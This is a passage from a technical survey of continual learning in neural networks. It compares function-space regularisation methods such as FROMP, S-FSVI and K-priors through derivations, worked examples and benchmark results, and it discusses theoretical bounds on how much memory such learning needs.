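| FROMP | 94.9 | 99.0 |

FROMP has the highest score on both benchmarks, but the margins are mostly small. On Permuted MNIST, choosing the examples instead of drawing them at random raises accuracy by almost seven points without the kernel, but by only 0.3 points with it. The kernel likewise adds almost seven points with random examples and 0.3 with chosen ones, so either component alone gives most of the gain from using both. On Split MNIST, choosing the examples makes no difference when the kernel is used. Pan and colleagues suggest that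 this is because random examples already bring accuracy close to the maximum.

The 63.1% reported for EWC on Split MNIST probably reflects a badly tuned baseline, since Van de Ven and colleagues obtained 99.1% with EWC on the same benchmark with separate heads, though with a different network. Split MNIST therefore gives little reason to prefer FROMP to a good weight penalty.

On a small artificial problem with two-dimensional inputs, the methods differed more in consistency. FROMP reached 99.6% over five tasks, close to the 99.7% of joint training. An earlier form of VCL with stored examples averaged 92%, with a standard deviation of ten points across runs. With ten times as much data per task, FROMP fell to 96.9% while joint training stayed at 99.7%.

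### Results on Split CIFAR

Split CIFAR in these experiments has six tasks, each with its own output head. The first is all of CIFAR-10, and each of the others has ten classes from CIFAR-100. With 200 stored examples per task, FROMP averaged 76.2% accuracy, compared with 73.5% for Synaptic Intelligence, 71.6% for EWC and 67.4% for VCL. Joint training on all six tasks reached 78.1%, and six separate networks averaged 73.6%.

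FROMP's lead over EWC came from higher accuracy on new tasks rather than from less forgetting. Just after learning each of tasks two to six, FROMP was on average 6.1 points more accurate than a separate network trained on that task, while EWC was only 0.2 points more accurate. Backward transfer was −2.6 points for FROMP and −2.3 for EWC, a difference well within the variation between runs. A penalty on outputs seems to have left the network freer to build on earlier learning, as one would expect if weight changes that preserve the stored outputs incur no penalty.

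With ten stored examples per task, FROMP averaged 70% using the highest-scoring examples and 45% using random ones, but this advantage shrank as the memory grew. When Pan and colleagues stored fewer examples, they raised $\tau$ in proportion, so each example in a memory of 40 received five times the weight of one in a memory of 200. This keeps the overall strength of the penalty about the same, but it cannot replace the information in the missing examples.

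The kernel added little on this benchmark. FROMP scored 75.6% without it, 0.6 points below the full method, a difference Pan and colleagues do not consider significant. They found a similar result on a longer sequence of 11 tasks. Several approximations could explain the small gain, since the kernel omits correlations between weights, between classes and between tasks, but the experiments did not vary these separately. On photographs, most of the benefit therefore came from matching the outputs on stored examples and, with a small memory, from choosing those examples well.

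### Learning the uncertainty as well

FROMP computes the variances of the weights after training and never optimises them. Rudner, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning via Sequential Function-Space Variational Inference*, train them along with the weights. Variational inference means picking, from a family of manageable distributions, the one closest to an exact posterior that is too hard to compute. In their method, S-FSVI, every weight has a mean and a variance, and together these define a distribution $q_t(f)$ over the network's function. For each task, the method maximises

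$$\mathbb E_{q_t}\bigl[\log p(y_t\mid f(X_t))\bigr]-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q_t(f)\,\|\,q_{t-1}(f)\bigr).$$

The first term rewards a good fit to the new labels $y_t$ on the new inputs $X_t$, and the second penalises any departure from the old distribution over functions. The KL divergence between two distributions over whole functions is not computable in general. S-FSVI therefore linearises the network, which makes both distributions Gaussian processes, and compares them at $n$ context points, most of which usually come from memory. For each output of the network, the divergence is

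$$\tfrac12\Bigl[\log\frac{|K^p|}{|K^q|}-n+\mathrm{Tr}\bigl((K^p)^{-1}K^q\bigr)+\Delta^\top(K^p)^{-1}\Delta\Bigr],$$

where $K^p$ and $K^q$ are the old and new kernel matrices and $\Delta$ is the change in the mean outputs. The last term has the same form as the penalty in FROMP. The other terms compare the covariances, so the learner also pays for becoming more or less certain than it was about old inputs. Rudner and colleagues prove that FROMP's objective is theirs without the covariance terms, up to a constant factor. FRCL's objective is the version for a random last layer, plus a penalty on that layer's weights.

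For large networks they simplify the objective further and keep only the diagonals of $K^p$ and $K^q$. If an old output has variance $p_j$ and its new variance is $q_j$, then context point $j$ contributes

$$\tfrac12\Bigl[\log\frac{p_j}{q_j}+\frac{q_j}{p_j}-1+\frac{\Delta_j^2}{p_j}\Bigr].$$

This version needs no matrix inversion, and its computation grows only linearly with the number of context points. But it ignores all correlations between inputs, which were the main reason for using a Gaussian process. It is essentially a penalty on squared output changes, stricter where the old network was more certain, plus a term that keeps the certainty steady.

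The table compares the three methods using results that Rudner and colleagues collected, mostly from the original papers. Sequential Omniglot has 50 tasks, each requiring the network to recognise the characters of one alphabet. Both methods tested on it stored two examples per character.

| Benchmark | FRCL (%) | FROMP (%) | S-FSVI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST, separate heads | 97.8 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
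| Split MNIST, shared head | – | 35.3 | 92.9 |
| Permuted MNIST | 94.3 | 94.9 | 95.8 |
| Split CIFAR, separate heads | – | 76.2 | 77.6 |
| Sequential Omniglot | 81.5 | – | 83.3 |

S-FSVI scores highest on every benchmark, usually by one or two points. On Split MNIST with a shared head, however, it appears to lead FROMP by 58 points. Most of that gap is probably an artefact, because Scannell, Mereu and colleagues (2024), in *Function-space Parameterization of Neural Networks for Sequential Learning*, later obtained 89.5% with FROMP using 200 stored examples per task. On Omniglot, Rudner and colleagues could not reproduce the published FRCL result with its authors' code, but still compared S-FSVI with the published figure.

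On Split CIFAR, S-FSVI had a backward transfer of −2.5 points, almost the same as FROMP. Its advantage again came from learning new tasks better. S-FSVI used a diagonal kernel, so correlations between stored examples do not seem essential to good results. This agrees with the kernel's small effect on FROMP's Split CIFAR score, but it is only indirect evidence because S-FSVI differs from FROMP in other ways too. A follow-up, *Sequential Function-Space Variational Inference via Gaussian Mixture Approximation* (2025), replaces the single Gaussian with a mixture.

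Rudner and colleagues found that S-FSVI did about as well with randomly chosen examples as with any selection rule they tried, but it still needed examples from the old tasks. With a shared head on Split MNIST, accuracy was 92.9% with the standard memory, 51.4% with one example per class, and 20.2% when the context points came only from the current task, which is no better than unprotected training. With separate heads, S-FSVI scored 99.6% without a memory, slightly more than with one. Good results on Split MNIST with separate heads are therefore not evidence that a method uses its memory well.

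### Inputs outside the memory

A kernel gives a numerical answer to how much the stored outputs reveal about the output at another old input $u$. Let $Z$ now be the stored inputs, and suppose training on a new task has left the outputs there exactly as they were. Under the Gaussian process, the expected change at $u$ is then zero, and the remaining variance is

$$k(u,u)-k_{uZ}K_{ZZ}^{-1}k_{Zu}.$$

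With a single stored input whose correlation with $u$ is $\rho$, a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the variance remains. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance, or 44% of the standard deviation. A correlation of 0.5 leaves 75% of the variance, so the stored input provides little information about $u$. Several stored inputs can together determine an output that none of them determines alone.

Closeness here depends on the Jacobians, which can differ greatly between photographs that look alike and be similar for photographs that look different. In the two-weight model with only A = (1, 1) in memory, the input (2, 2) has a correlation of 1 with A, so holding the output at A constant also fixes the output at (2, 2). The input (1, −1) has a correlation of zero with A, so its output could still be anything.

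The estimate describes what is likely if the weights vary at random. Training on a new task moves them in a particular direction, which the stored inputs may not constrain. Suppose another old input has features (2, 1). Its correlation with A is 0.95, and its output under the old weights (1, 1) is 3. As an earlier section showed, learning B while holding the output at A constant moves the weights to (0, 2). The output at (2, 1) then falls by a third, to 2. The kernel had left a standard deviation of 0.71 there, so a change of this size was not surprising. The penalty is zero throughout, because FROMP and S-FSVI compare outputs only at the points they check and do not penalise the uncertainty that remains elsewhere.

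Far from the stored inputs, the kernel values are close to zero and the estimate returns to the prior. This does not help protect an old class that has no similar example in memory, but it can help detect a new task. When unfamiliar data arrives, neither the current network nor the copy from the previous task has trained on anything like it, so their predictions should be similar, whereas they should differ on data from the current task. Following an idea from Titsias and colleagues, Pan and colleagues use a statistical test of this difference to find unlabelled task boundaries in Permuted MNIST.

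All these estimates also depend on the kernel being accurate at inputs where nobody has checked it. Scannell and colleagues tested a related use of the kernel, updating a trained network's predictions with new data without retraining. The updates improved predictions on three small regression datasets but not in initial experiments on images. The researchers think this is because the neural tangent kernel is unlikely to be accurate outside the training data. The problem is milder at first for a discarded old image, since the network did train on it, but the kernel becomes less reliable as later tasks change the Jacobians.

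## The error from examples left out of memory: an exact account from 2021

A Gaussian process estimates the likely size of the change at an old input outside the memory, but it treats the weight changes as random. In *Knowledge-Adaptation Priors*, Khan and Swaroop (2021) showed that, for a class of simple models, the gradient of the loss on all past data differs from the gradient of a penalty on the stored examples by an exact sum, with one term for each omitted example. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (2023), distillation should ideally use all the old training data, and this sum measures the effect of using less. The sum depends on where the new task moves the weights, so nobody can calculate it before training on that task.

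### A penalty with the same gradient as the past loss

Training needs only the gradient of the loss. If a penalty had the same gradient as the past loss at every setting of the weights, adding it to the new task's loss would give the same answer as joint training. Khan and Swaroop designed their knowledge-adaptation prior, or K-prior, to match this gradient as closely as possible by penalising changes in both the outputs and the weights.

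The proof concerns generalised linear models. Such a model computes a score $f_i(w)=\phi_i^\top w$ from a fixed list of features $\phi_i$ and converts it into a prediction $h(f_i)$. The prediction is the score itself in linear regression and the probability $h(f)=1/(1+e^{-f})$ in two-class logistic regression. With the usual loss for either model, the gradient on an example with label $y_i$ is the prediction error times the features, or $\phi_i\,[h(f_i)-y_i]$.

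Suppose the old training minimised

$$L(w)=\sum_{i\in D}\ell\bigl(y_i,\,h(f_i(w))\bigr)+\frac{\delta}{2}\|w\|^2$$

and ended at the weights $w_*$. The K-prior replaces each label with the old model's prediction, and pulls the weights towards $w_*$ instead of towards zero:

$$K(w)=\sum_{i\in D}\ell\bigl(h(f_i(w_*)),\,h(f_i(w))\bigr)+\frac{\delta}{2}\|w-w_*\|^2 .$$

The sum is ordinary distillation from the old model. Its gradient has the same form as before, with the old predictions in place of the labels:

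$$\nabla K(w)=\sum_{i\in D}\phi_i\bigl[h(f_i(w))-h(f_i(w_*))\bigr]+\delta(w-w_*).$$

Adding and subtracting $y_i$ inside the brackets separates the terms that contain $w$ from those that contain $w_*$:

$$\nabla K(w)=\Bigl\{\sum_{i\in D}\phi_i\bigl[h(f_i(w))-y_i\bigr]+\delta w\Bigr\}-\Bigl\{\sum_{i\in D}\phi_i\bigl[h(f_i(w_*))-y_i\bigr]+\delta w_*\Bigr\}.$$

The expression in the left-hand braces is the gradient of the past loss at $w$, and the one in the right-hand braces is the same gradient at $w_*$. Therefore

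$$\nabla K(w)=\nabla L(w)-\nabla L(w_*)=\nabla L(w),$$

because the gradient is zero at a minimum. The K-prior needs no old labels, since everything they contributed to the gradient is already in $w_*$.

The proof requires the features to stay fixed, because otherwise the $\phi_i$ in the two braces would differ. It also requires the old weights to be at the exact minimum. If the old training stopped early, the K-prior's gradient is wrong by the constant vector $\nabla L(w_*)$.

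The method may be as slow as joint training when the memory holds every past input. The result is useful mainly as a starting point for calculating what happens when the memory is smaller.

### The sum over omitted examples

Suppose the memory $M$ holds only some of the past inputs, and $K_M$ is the K-prior with its sum restricted to them. Subtracting its gradient from the true one cancels the stored examples and the weight penalty, which leaves

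$$e(w)=\nabla L(w)-\nabla K_M(w)=\sum_{i\notin M}\phi_i\bigl[h(f_i(w))-h(f_i(w_*))\bigr].$$

Each omitted example contributes an error equal to its features times the change in its prediction, so an example whose prediction stays the same causes no error, however unusual it is. Errors from different examples can also cancel.

Training with the subset stops at weights $\hat w$ where the gradients of the new task's loss and $K_M$ sum to zero. At that point the gradient of the joint loss equals $e(\hat w)$. If this error is not zero, joint training would continue from there, because $\hat w$ does not minimise the loss on both tasks. The second condition of the proof then no longer holds when a third task arrives, and the error from the second task carries over into the third.

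Replay on the same subset has a different error. It trains on the true labels, so the missing part of the gradient is

$$\sum_{i\notin M}\phi_i\bigl[h(f_i(w))-y_i\bigr].$$

This is generally not zero at $w_*$. Replay on a few examples can move the weights from their old values even when there is no new task, because the omitted labels are no longer there to balance the stored ones. The K-prior's error is zero until the weights move.

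### An example with three inputs

Take a linear regression with two weights, no weight penalty, and three past inputs with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The old weights are (1, 1), so the old predictions are 1, 1 and 2. Suppose the weights move to (1, 0). The predictions become 1, 0 and 1, which are changes of 0, −1 and −1. The true gradient of the past loss is

$$0\cdot(1,0)-1\cdot(0,1)-1\cdot(1,1)=(-1,-2).$$

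A training step moves against the gradient, so a step on the past loss would raise both weights, especially the one that has fallen to zero. If the memory holds only (1, 0), the gradient is (0, 0) and does not counteract the change, although two of the three old predictions are now wrong by 1. If the memory holds only (1, 1), the gradient is (−1, −1), so a step still raises both weights, but it raises the fallen one less than a step on the full past loss would.

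Replay behaves differently from the K-prior on the same inputs. Suppose the labels were 0, 0 and 3. The old weights still minimise the squared error, because the errors of 1, 1 and −1 cancel once multiplied by the features. Replay on the input (1, 0) alone has the gradient (1, 0) at the old weights, so it immediately starts to lower the first weight. With the K-prior, the weights stay at their old values until training on a new task changes them.

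### Why the worst omissions are unknown in advance

The obvious policy is to store the examples whose predictions will change most. However, those changes depend on the new weights $w$, and the learner has to choose its memory before it has them. Khan and Swaroop therefore approximate the error with quantities available at the end of the old task. For a small movement, the change in a prediction is roughly its rate of change times the movement:

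$$h(f_i(w))-h(f_i(w_*))\approx h'(f_i(w_*))\,\phi_i^\top(w-w_*).$$

Substituting this into the sum gives

$$e(w)\approx G_{\notin M}\,(w-w_*),\qquad G_{\notin M}=\sum_{i\notin M}\phi_i\,h'(f_i(w_*))\,\phi_i^\top .$$

The matrix $G_{\notin M}$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix of the omitted examples. The learner can compute it before discarding them, but the other factor, the weight change $w-w_*$, depends on the next task. Ideally, the examples in memory would be chosen so that $G_{\notin M}$ times this weight change is zero. Without knowing the change, the learner can only guard against large errors in general, for instance by storing the examples responsible for the matrix's largest eigenvalues. Khan and Swaroop suggest this, but their experiments use FROMP's selection rule, which needs less computation.

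In the three-input example $h'=1$, so the approximation is exact. If the memory holds only (1, 1), the matrix for the other two inputs is the identity, and a weight change of length 1 always causes an error of 1. If it holds only (1, 0) or only (0, 1), a weight change of the same length can cause an error as large as 2.6. The input (1, 1) is therefore the safest to store when nothing is known about the next task.

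The safest choice may not be the best one. The table shows the result of learning one new example with target 0, starting from the old weights. The damage is the sum of the squared changes in the three old predictions.

| Stored old inputs | New input (0, 1): final weights | Damage | New input (1, 1): final weights | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | (1.2, 0.6) | 0.24 | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.96 |
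| Only (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | (1, −1) | 8 |
| Only (0, 1) | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | (−1, 1) | 8 |
| Only (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 |

Storing (0, 1) does less damage than storing any other single input when the new input is also (0, 1). But when the new input is (1, 1), storing (0, 1) does more than five times as much damage as storing (1, 1).

The table covers six cases with one stored input. In four of them, training ends with the stored prediction unchanged, so the output penalty is zero and all the damage is to predictions for inputs outside the memory.

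The K-prior needs no labels for the stored inputs, so they do not have to be old examples. Khan and Swaroop show that a memory built from singular vectors of the feature matrix could in theory recover the gradient exactly. *Compact Memory for Continual Logistic Regression* develops a way to estimate such a memory.

### K-priors against replay

Khan and Swaroop tested K-priors on USPS, a dataset with 7,291 small training images of handwritten digits. The model had to tell odd digits from even ones. They tested four kinds of change to a trained model: adding all the 9s at once when it had never seen one, removing every 8 from the training data, changing the strength of the penalty on the weights, and changing the model's type or size.

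With logistic regression and a small neural network, K-priors usually came close to joint training while storing 2 to 5% of the past data, which would be roughly 150 to 360 images for the full dataset. Replay on the same stored examples did worse throughout. The hardest change for logistic regression was removing the 8s. To stay near 90% accuracy after that change, K-priors needed 5% of the past data and replay needed 10%.

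A small memory also reduced the computation. The next table gives the number of backward passes, in thousands, that the neural network took to reach 97% accuracy. A backward pass computes the gradient for one example. K-priors and replay both stored 10% of the past data.

| Change | Joint training | K-prior | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the 9s | 1,900 | 330 | not reached |
| Remove the 8s | 1,800 | 120 | 340 |
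| Change the weight penalty | 2,700 | 54 | not reached |
| Change the network's size | 3,124 | 68 | not reached |

Khan and Swaroop attribute the K-prior's advantage over replay to the extra information in the old predictions, but some of that advantage comes from the old weights, $w_*$. The K-prior pulls the weights towards $w_*$, whereas the ordinary penalty in joint training and replay pulls them towards zero. When Khan and Swaroop removed $w_*$ from the weight penalty in logistic regression, accuracy always fell, most of all when the model had to learn new data.

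The choice of stored examples may matter too. Both methods stored the examples the old model was least certain about. That may suit a penalty on predictions better than training on true labels, since the memory lacks the ordinary examples that would balance the ambiguous ones. Khan and Swaroop compared this choice with a random one for replay and found little difference, but they made that comparison only on a dataset about people's incomes.

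These tests involve a single change to a trained model, so they do not show how the error builds up over a sequence of tasks. K-priors also did less well on photographs. Khan and Swaroop trained a convolutional network on 90% of CIFAR-10 and then added the other 10%, chosen at random. This should be easy, because the new images are of the same kind as the old ones. K-priors beat replay, but even with half the past data in memory they did clearly worse than joint training. Softening the predictions with a temperature, as in *Learning without Forgetting*, narrowed the gap.

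### What changes when the features move

In a deep network the Jacobian $J_i(w)$ takes the place of the fixed features, and it changes during training. Let $r_i=h(f_i(w_*))-y_i$ be the old network's error on example $i$. The same steps as in the proof now give, with every past input in memory,

$$\nabla K(w)=\nabla L(w)-\Bigl(\sum_{i\in D}J_i(w)^\top r_i+\delta w_*\Bigr).$$

In the linear model the bracket was the gradient at $w_*$, which is zero. Here it combines the old errors with the *new* Jacobians, so it is zero at $w_*$ but not generally elsewhere. Subtracting the condition that the old gradient was zero, $\sum_i J_i(w_*)^\top r_i+\delta w_*=0$, turns the bracket into a sum of changes in the Jacobian. With a limited memory, the whole error is

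$$\nabla L(w)-\nabla K_M(w)=\sum_{i\notin M}J_i(w)^\top\bigl[h(f_i(w))-h(f_i(w_*))\bigr]+\sum_{i\in D}\bigl[J_i(w)-J_i(w_*)\bigr]^\top r_i .$$

The sum over $i\notin M$ is the error from omitted examples, as before. The sum over all of $D$ remains even if the memory holds every input. This second sum vanishes when the Jacobians stay fixed or when the old network predicted every label perfectly.

A model with one weight can show this. Suppose it outputs $w$ on one input and $w^2$ on another, with labels 0 and 1.5. The squared error has a minimum at $w_*=1$, where both outputs are 1 and the errors are 1 and −0.5. If a new task moves the weight to 2, the Jacobians are 1 and 4, and the true gradient of the past loss is $1\cdot2+4\cdot2.5=12$. The output penalty compares the new outputs, 2 and 4, with the old ones, so its gradient is $1\cdot1+4\cdot3=13$. The two gradients differ even though both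 examples are in memory, because the Jacobian on the second input rose from 2 to 4 and the old error there was −0.5.

The extra term may sometimes help. Khan and Swaroop show that the gradient of standard distillation contains a term of the same form, which pushes the new network away from examples that the old one fitted badly. They suggest this may be one reason a distilled network can do better than one trained from scratch.

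### A weight penalty for the examples outside the memory

The Gauss-Newton matrix also suggests a way to reduce the error. A learner can compute $G_{\notin M}$ while it still has the data, keep the matrix, and add the penalty

$$\tfrac12\,(w-w_*)^\top G_{\notin M}\,(w-w_*),$$

whose gradient is exactly the approximate error. In the three-input example with only (1, 1) in memory, $G_{\notin M}$ is the identity, so the penalty is the plain $\tfrac12\|w-w_*\|^2$. Adding it to the stored output penalty gives the same final weights as keeping all three inputs, (1.2, 0.6) for the new input (0, 1).

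For a large network, one can keep only the diagonal of the matrix, as EWC does. With (1, 0) in memory instead, the matrix for the omitted inputs has off-diagonal entries, so the diagonal version ends at about (1, 0.67), close but not equal to the joint answer.

If the memory is empty, the penalty covers all the past data, and the method is weight regularisation alone. Khan and Swaroop show that such penalties are a first-order approximation to the K-prior. The approximation becomes unreliable when predictions change a great deal, because it uses $h'$ at the old weights. For example, if a logistic model's probability for an example falls from 99% to 50%, the prediction has changed by 0.49, but the approximation gives a change of only about 0.05. An example that looked safe to omit can therefore cause a large error later. Weight penalties did poorly in the USPS tests when all the 9s arrived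 together, but relatively well on datasets where the new examples were a random sample of the same data.

Daxberger, Swaroop and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Continual Learning by Accurate Gradient Reconstructions of the past*, combined the weight penalty with two uses of memory. Khan (2024), in *How to Build Machines That Adapt Quickly*, a conference talk, gives a simplified derivation for the squared error. Apart from constant factors, the network minimises

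$$L_t(w)+\tfrac12(w-w_*)^\top H_{\notin M}(w-w_*)+\tfrac12\sum_{i\in M_1}\bigl(f_i(w)-f_i(w_*)\bigr)^2+\sum_{i\in M_2}r_i\,f_i(w).$$

The matrix $H_{\notin M}$ describes the curvature of the past loss on examples in neither memory, so that stored examples are not counted twice. The sum over $M_1$ penalises changes in the network's outputs on stored examples. The sum over $M_2$ corrects for changes in the features, and it needs the old labels because $r_i$ is the old network's error. For an example in both memories, the two terms add up to the ordinary loss on its true label, apart from a constant, which is why Daxberger and colleagues describe the correction as replay.

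In the talk, Khan matches each term to a kind of example. The weight penalty suits easy examples, whose predictions should change little, while the output penalty suits ambiguous ones. Replay suits examples that the old network misclassified or that are otherwise atypical. But he says nobody can reliably assign examples to these groups without assumptions about the future, since the new weights are unknown.

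### Results on ImageNet

Daxberger and colleagues tested the combination on Split CIFAR, Split Tiny ImageNet and the full ImageNet dataset. For ImageNet, they divided about 1.2 million photographs into ten tasks of 100 classes each and trained a ResNet-18. The memory held between 200 and 10,000 examples per task, at most 7.5% of the data. Khan reproduces these results in the talk and describes the stored examples as a random selection.

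With the output penalty alone, accuracy was poor when the memory was small, rose as the memory grew to 3.8% of the data, and then started to fall. Adding the weight penalty improved accuracy with small memories but not with large ones. Adding replay as well gave a substantial gain even with the largest memory.

This pattern fits the two parts of the error in a deep network. When few examples are stored, most of the error should come from omitted predictions, which the weight penalty partly covers. As more are stored, this part shrinks, but the error from moving features remains. Daxberger and colleagues similarly hypothesise that accuracy declines above 3.8% because more stored examples contribute more of this second error, which accumulates from task to task. The results are consistent with the hypothesis, but accuracy does not measure either part of the error directly.

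Khan reports 78% accuracy with all three terms and the 7.5% memory. Across the benchmarks, Daxberger and colleagues report more than 80% of the performance of joint training with less than 10% of the past data. The 80% is a ratio of accuracies, so part of the loss from omitting data remains. Forgetting over the ten ImageNet tasks was also lower with the combined method than with the output penalty or EWC alone. All these results are for the easier, task-incremental setting.

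### Posterior correction

Khan (2025), in *Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction*, extended the account from single sets of weights to probability distributions over them. Let $q_t$ be the distribution after $t$ examples. It is the best choice from some manageable family, such as Gaussians, for the sum of the past losses $\ell_i$ and a prior $p_0$. Khan uses an earlier result that any such distribution has the form

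$$q_t(w)\propto p_0(w)\prod_{i=1}^{t}e^{-\hat\ell_i(w)},$$

if the prior belongs to the same family. Each $\hat\ell_i$ is a simpler function that stands in for the true loss $\ell_i$. If the Gaussian has a fixed covariance, $\hat\ell_i$ is a straight-line function of the weights. If its covariance can take any form, $\hat\ell_i$ is quadratic.

When a new example arrives with loss $\ell_{\text{new}}$, joint training would minimise the expected new and old losses plus $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0)$. Replacing $p_0$ with the expression for it in terms of $q_t$ gives the same objective in another form, apart from a constant:

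$$\mathbb E_q[\ell_{\text{new}}]+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_t)+\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mathbb E_q\bigl[\ell_i-\hat\ell_i\bigr].$$

The first two terms are the usual Bayesian update, with the old distribution as the prior for the new data. Methods such as variational continual learning use only these terms and leave out the sum, a correction that measures how much each old loss differs from its substitute for weights that are likely under the new distribution.

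The correction depends on how much $q_t$ already records. For linear regression with a fixed covariance, each correction term is

$$\ell_i(w)-\hat\ell_i(w)=\tfrac12\bigl(f_i(w)-f_i(w_*)\bigr)^2+\text{constant},$$

which is the output penalty, and every omitted input causes an error. With a full covariance matrix, the quadratic substitute equals the true loss. The correction is then zero, so the learner needs no old examples at all. In the three-input example, the old weights and the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) are enough to reproduce the joint answer for any new task. For a deep network, a matrix of this kind would be impractically large, and it would no longer be exact.

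For a neural network with a fixed covariance, the correction for one example is approximately

$$\ell\bigl(h(f_i(w_*)),\,h(f_i(w))\bigr)+r_i\bigl[f_i(w)-f_i^{\text{lin}}(w)\bigr],$$

where $f_i^{\text{lin}}$ is the straight-line approximation to the network's output at the old weights. The first term matches the old prediction. The second is the old error times the failure of the straight line, and its gradient is the Jacobian term from the K-prior analysis. In the one-weight model, the output $w^2$ has the approximation $2w-1$. At $w=2$ the two differ by 1, and the gradient of the correction is $-0.5\cdot(4-2)=-1$, exactly the difference between 12 and 13.

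The K-prior is thus the special case with a fixed covariance. A more flexible distribution reduces the correction that the memory has to provide, but requires storing more about the weights. Khan also uses the same equation to derive methods for federated learning, in which separate devices train on data they do not share. Each device keeps its own examples, so the devices can repeat the correction until the error disappears, as long as the procedure converges. A continual learner cannot do this once it has discarded its data.

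For continual learning, Khan proposes two memories. One stores examples with a large $r_i$ and their labels for replay, because their errors grow as the features move. The other is used only to match predictions, so it can hold unlabelled inputs, including artificial ones that summarise many examples. The paper contains derivations but no new benchmark results, and it leaves open how to fill these memories. Khan would store whatever minimises future corrections, but he considers this extremely difficult because the future tasks are unknown.

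## How much memory is needed and which examples to keep

Choosing the best memory requires knowing the future tasks, but we can still ask how much memory would be enough whatever those tasks are. In the worst case, the memory needed grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Experiments on ordinary benchmarks show how much accuracy a learner loses in practice with a small memory, and that some forgetting happens even when it keeps all past data.

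### Remembering every acceptable solution

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, start from a yes-or-no standard, such as an average error below some limit. Let $S_t$ be the set of all weights that meet the standard on task $t$. A learner avoids forgetting if its weights after task $t$ lie in

$$S_1\cap S_2\cap\dots\cap S_t .$$

Knoblauch and colleagues call a learner optimal if it achieves this for every sequence of tasks from an allowed collection. When task $t$ arrives, the learner has the data for $S_t$, but for the earlier sets it has only its weights and whatever it stored.

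They first show that an optimal learner generally has to solve an NP-hard problem, for which no known algorithm is fast in every case. Finding weights that suit all the tasks is at least as hard as deciding whether the set of weights that suit the new task overlaps the intersection of the sets for the old tasks. The proof relies on earlier hardness results for polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides. Even a linear model can produce polytopes, because requiring an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on one example confines the weights to the space between two parallel planes, and the weights that meet many such requirements form a polytope.

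The linear model is a weak illustration, however, because a learner that had kept all these inequalities could find suitable weights quickly by linear programming. Hardness is more plausible for deep networks, whose acceptable sets have much more complicated shapes. But joint training of a deep network often works well even though it isn't guaranteed to find the best weights either.

The second result is that an optimal learner needs "perfect memory". Two settings of the weights are equivalent if every allowed task accepts both or rejects both. A learner has perfect memory if it can reconstruct at least one setting from each group of equivalent settings that all the tasks so far accept. If it has lost track of whether a particular setting is still acceptable, and the next task accepts only that setting and its equivalents, it cannot tell whether a solution exists. This argument requires the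 allowed tasks to include such a case, and it applies only to sequences of tasks that have a common solution.

A learner can have perfect memory without keeping all the data. In linear regression with two weights, the average squared error on a task is a quadratic function with six coefficients. Those six numbers determine $S_t$ exactly, however many examples the task has. Deep networks generally have no exact summary this short. Knoblauch and colleagues argue that the need for perfect memory explains why replay has usually done better than weight penalties. Stored examples approximate the old sets, while penalties rely on an assumed shape for them that is often wrong. This is plausible, but the theorem does not show that one imperfect memory is better than another, and a few hundred stored examples are also an imperfect memory.

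### A lower bound in bits

Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, measure memory in bits. Their learner is given $k$ tasks in sequence, with unlimited examples from each, but can carry only a fixed number of bits from one task to the next. At the end it must, with 99% probability, produce a single classifier with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on every task. Chen and colleagues assume that some classifier in a known class fits all the tasks perfectly.

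Let $b$ be the number of bits needed to write down one input. Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For some classes, the learner needs a number of bits of at least the order of

$$\frac{k\,d\,b}{\varepsilon}.$$

This bound doubles if the number of tasks doubles or the permitted error is halved. Apart from logarithmic factors, it equals the memory needed to keep an adequate training sample from every task, about $d/\varepsilon$ examples each, and train on them all at the end. No method can use much less memory than this in the worst case. Yet any single classifier in the class takes only about $db$ bits to write down. The learner needs the rest of the memory to keep details of the early tasks that may matter later.

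The proof models the learner as three people who pass messages, where each message represents the contents of the learner's memory. Alice sees the early tasks and sends a message to Bob. Bob sees the last task and sends a message to Charlie, who has to classify one test example.

In a simplified version, Alice has a table of secret numbers with $k$ rows and $d$ columns, and each secret number has the label 1. Bob gets a single row. For each cell in that row, he has a long list of other numbers with the label 0. Charlie receives one number for one cell of the row and must say whether it is the secret number or comes from Bob's list. Because Alice doesn't know which row Bob will get, a message from her that is much shorter than $kd$ bits carries almost no information about the secret number Charlie needs. Bob then has to describe his long lists to Charlie, which also takes about $kd$ bits.

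Charlie is essential to the argument. With only Alice and Bob, Alice could send any classifier that fits her tasks, and Bob could override it on his own inputs. The combined classifier would be right on every task, but it might be far too long to store.

The bound has limited relevance to ordinary networks. It covers everything the learner carries forward, including the weights. A ResNet-18's 11 million weights already occupy about 350 million bits at the usual 32 bits each, so the bound does not imply that such a network must store old examples. It also concerns classes that Chen and colleagues constructed to be difficult. They acknowledge the view that worst-case bounds are often a poor guide to practical progress, especially in machine learning.

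They also show that the bound falls sharply if the learner can go through the whole sequence more than once. With $c$ passes, the memory needed is about

$$\left(\frac{k}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2/c} d\,b,$$

leaving out factors that grow more slowly. For ten tasks and a permitted error of 1%, the first factor is 1,000 with two passes, about 32 with four and about 4 with ten. In each pass, the learner trains a new classifier on a small sample that favours examples the previous classifiers got wrong. The final answer is a majority vote. A robot that keeps returning to the same places could learn in this way, but a learner whose old data is gone could not.

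### Guarantees for related tasks

Peng, Tadipatri and colleagues (2026), in *Recovery Guarantees for Continual Learning of Dependent Tasks*, obtain more encouraging results by assuming much more about the tasks. In their model, the same unknown function produces the targets in every task, with some noise. The inputs of each task are a fixed transformation of earlier inputs, as when the same digits return at a different angle. The learner stores $n_t$ examples from task $t$. If every $n_t$ is large enough, replay that gives all $T$ tasks equal weight has an average squared error of at most about

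$$\frac{C}{T\,\min_t n_t},$$

where $C$ depends on the number of weights, the noise and the spread of the inputs. The task with the fewest stored examples determines the bound, which favours keeping the same number from each. The result holds for memories filled at random.

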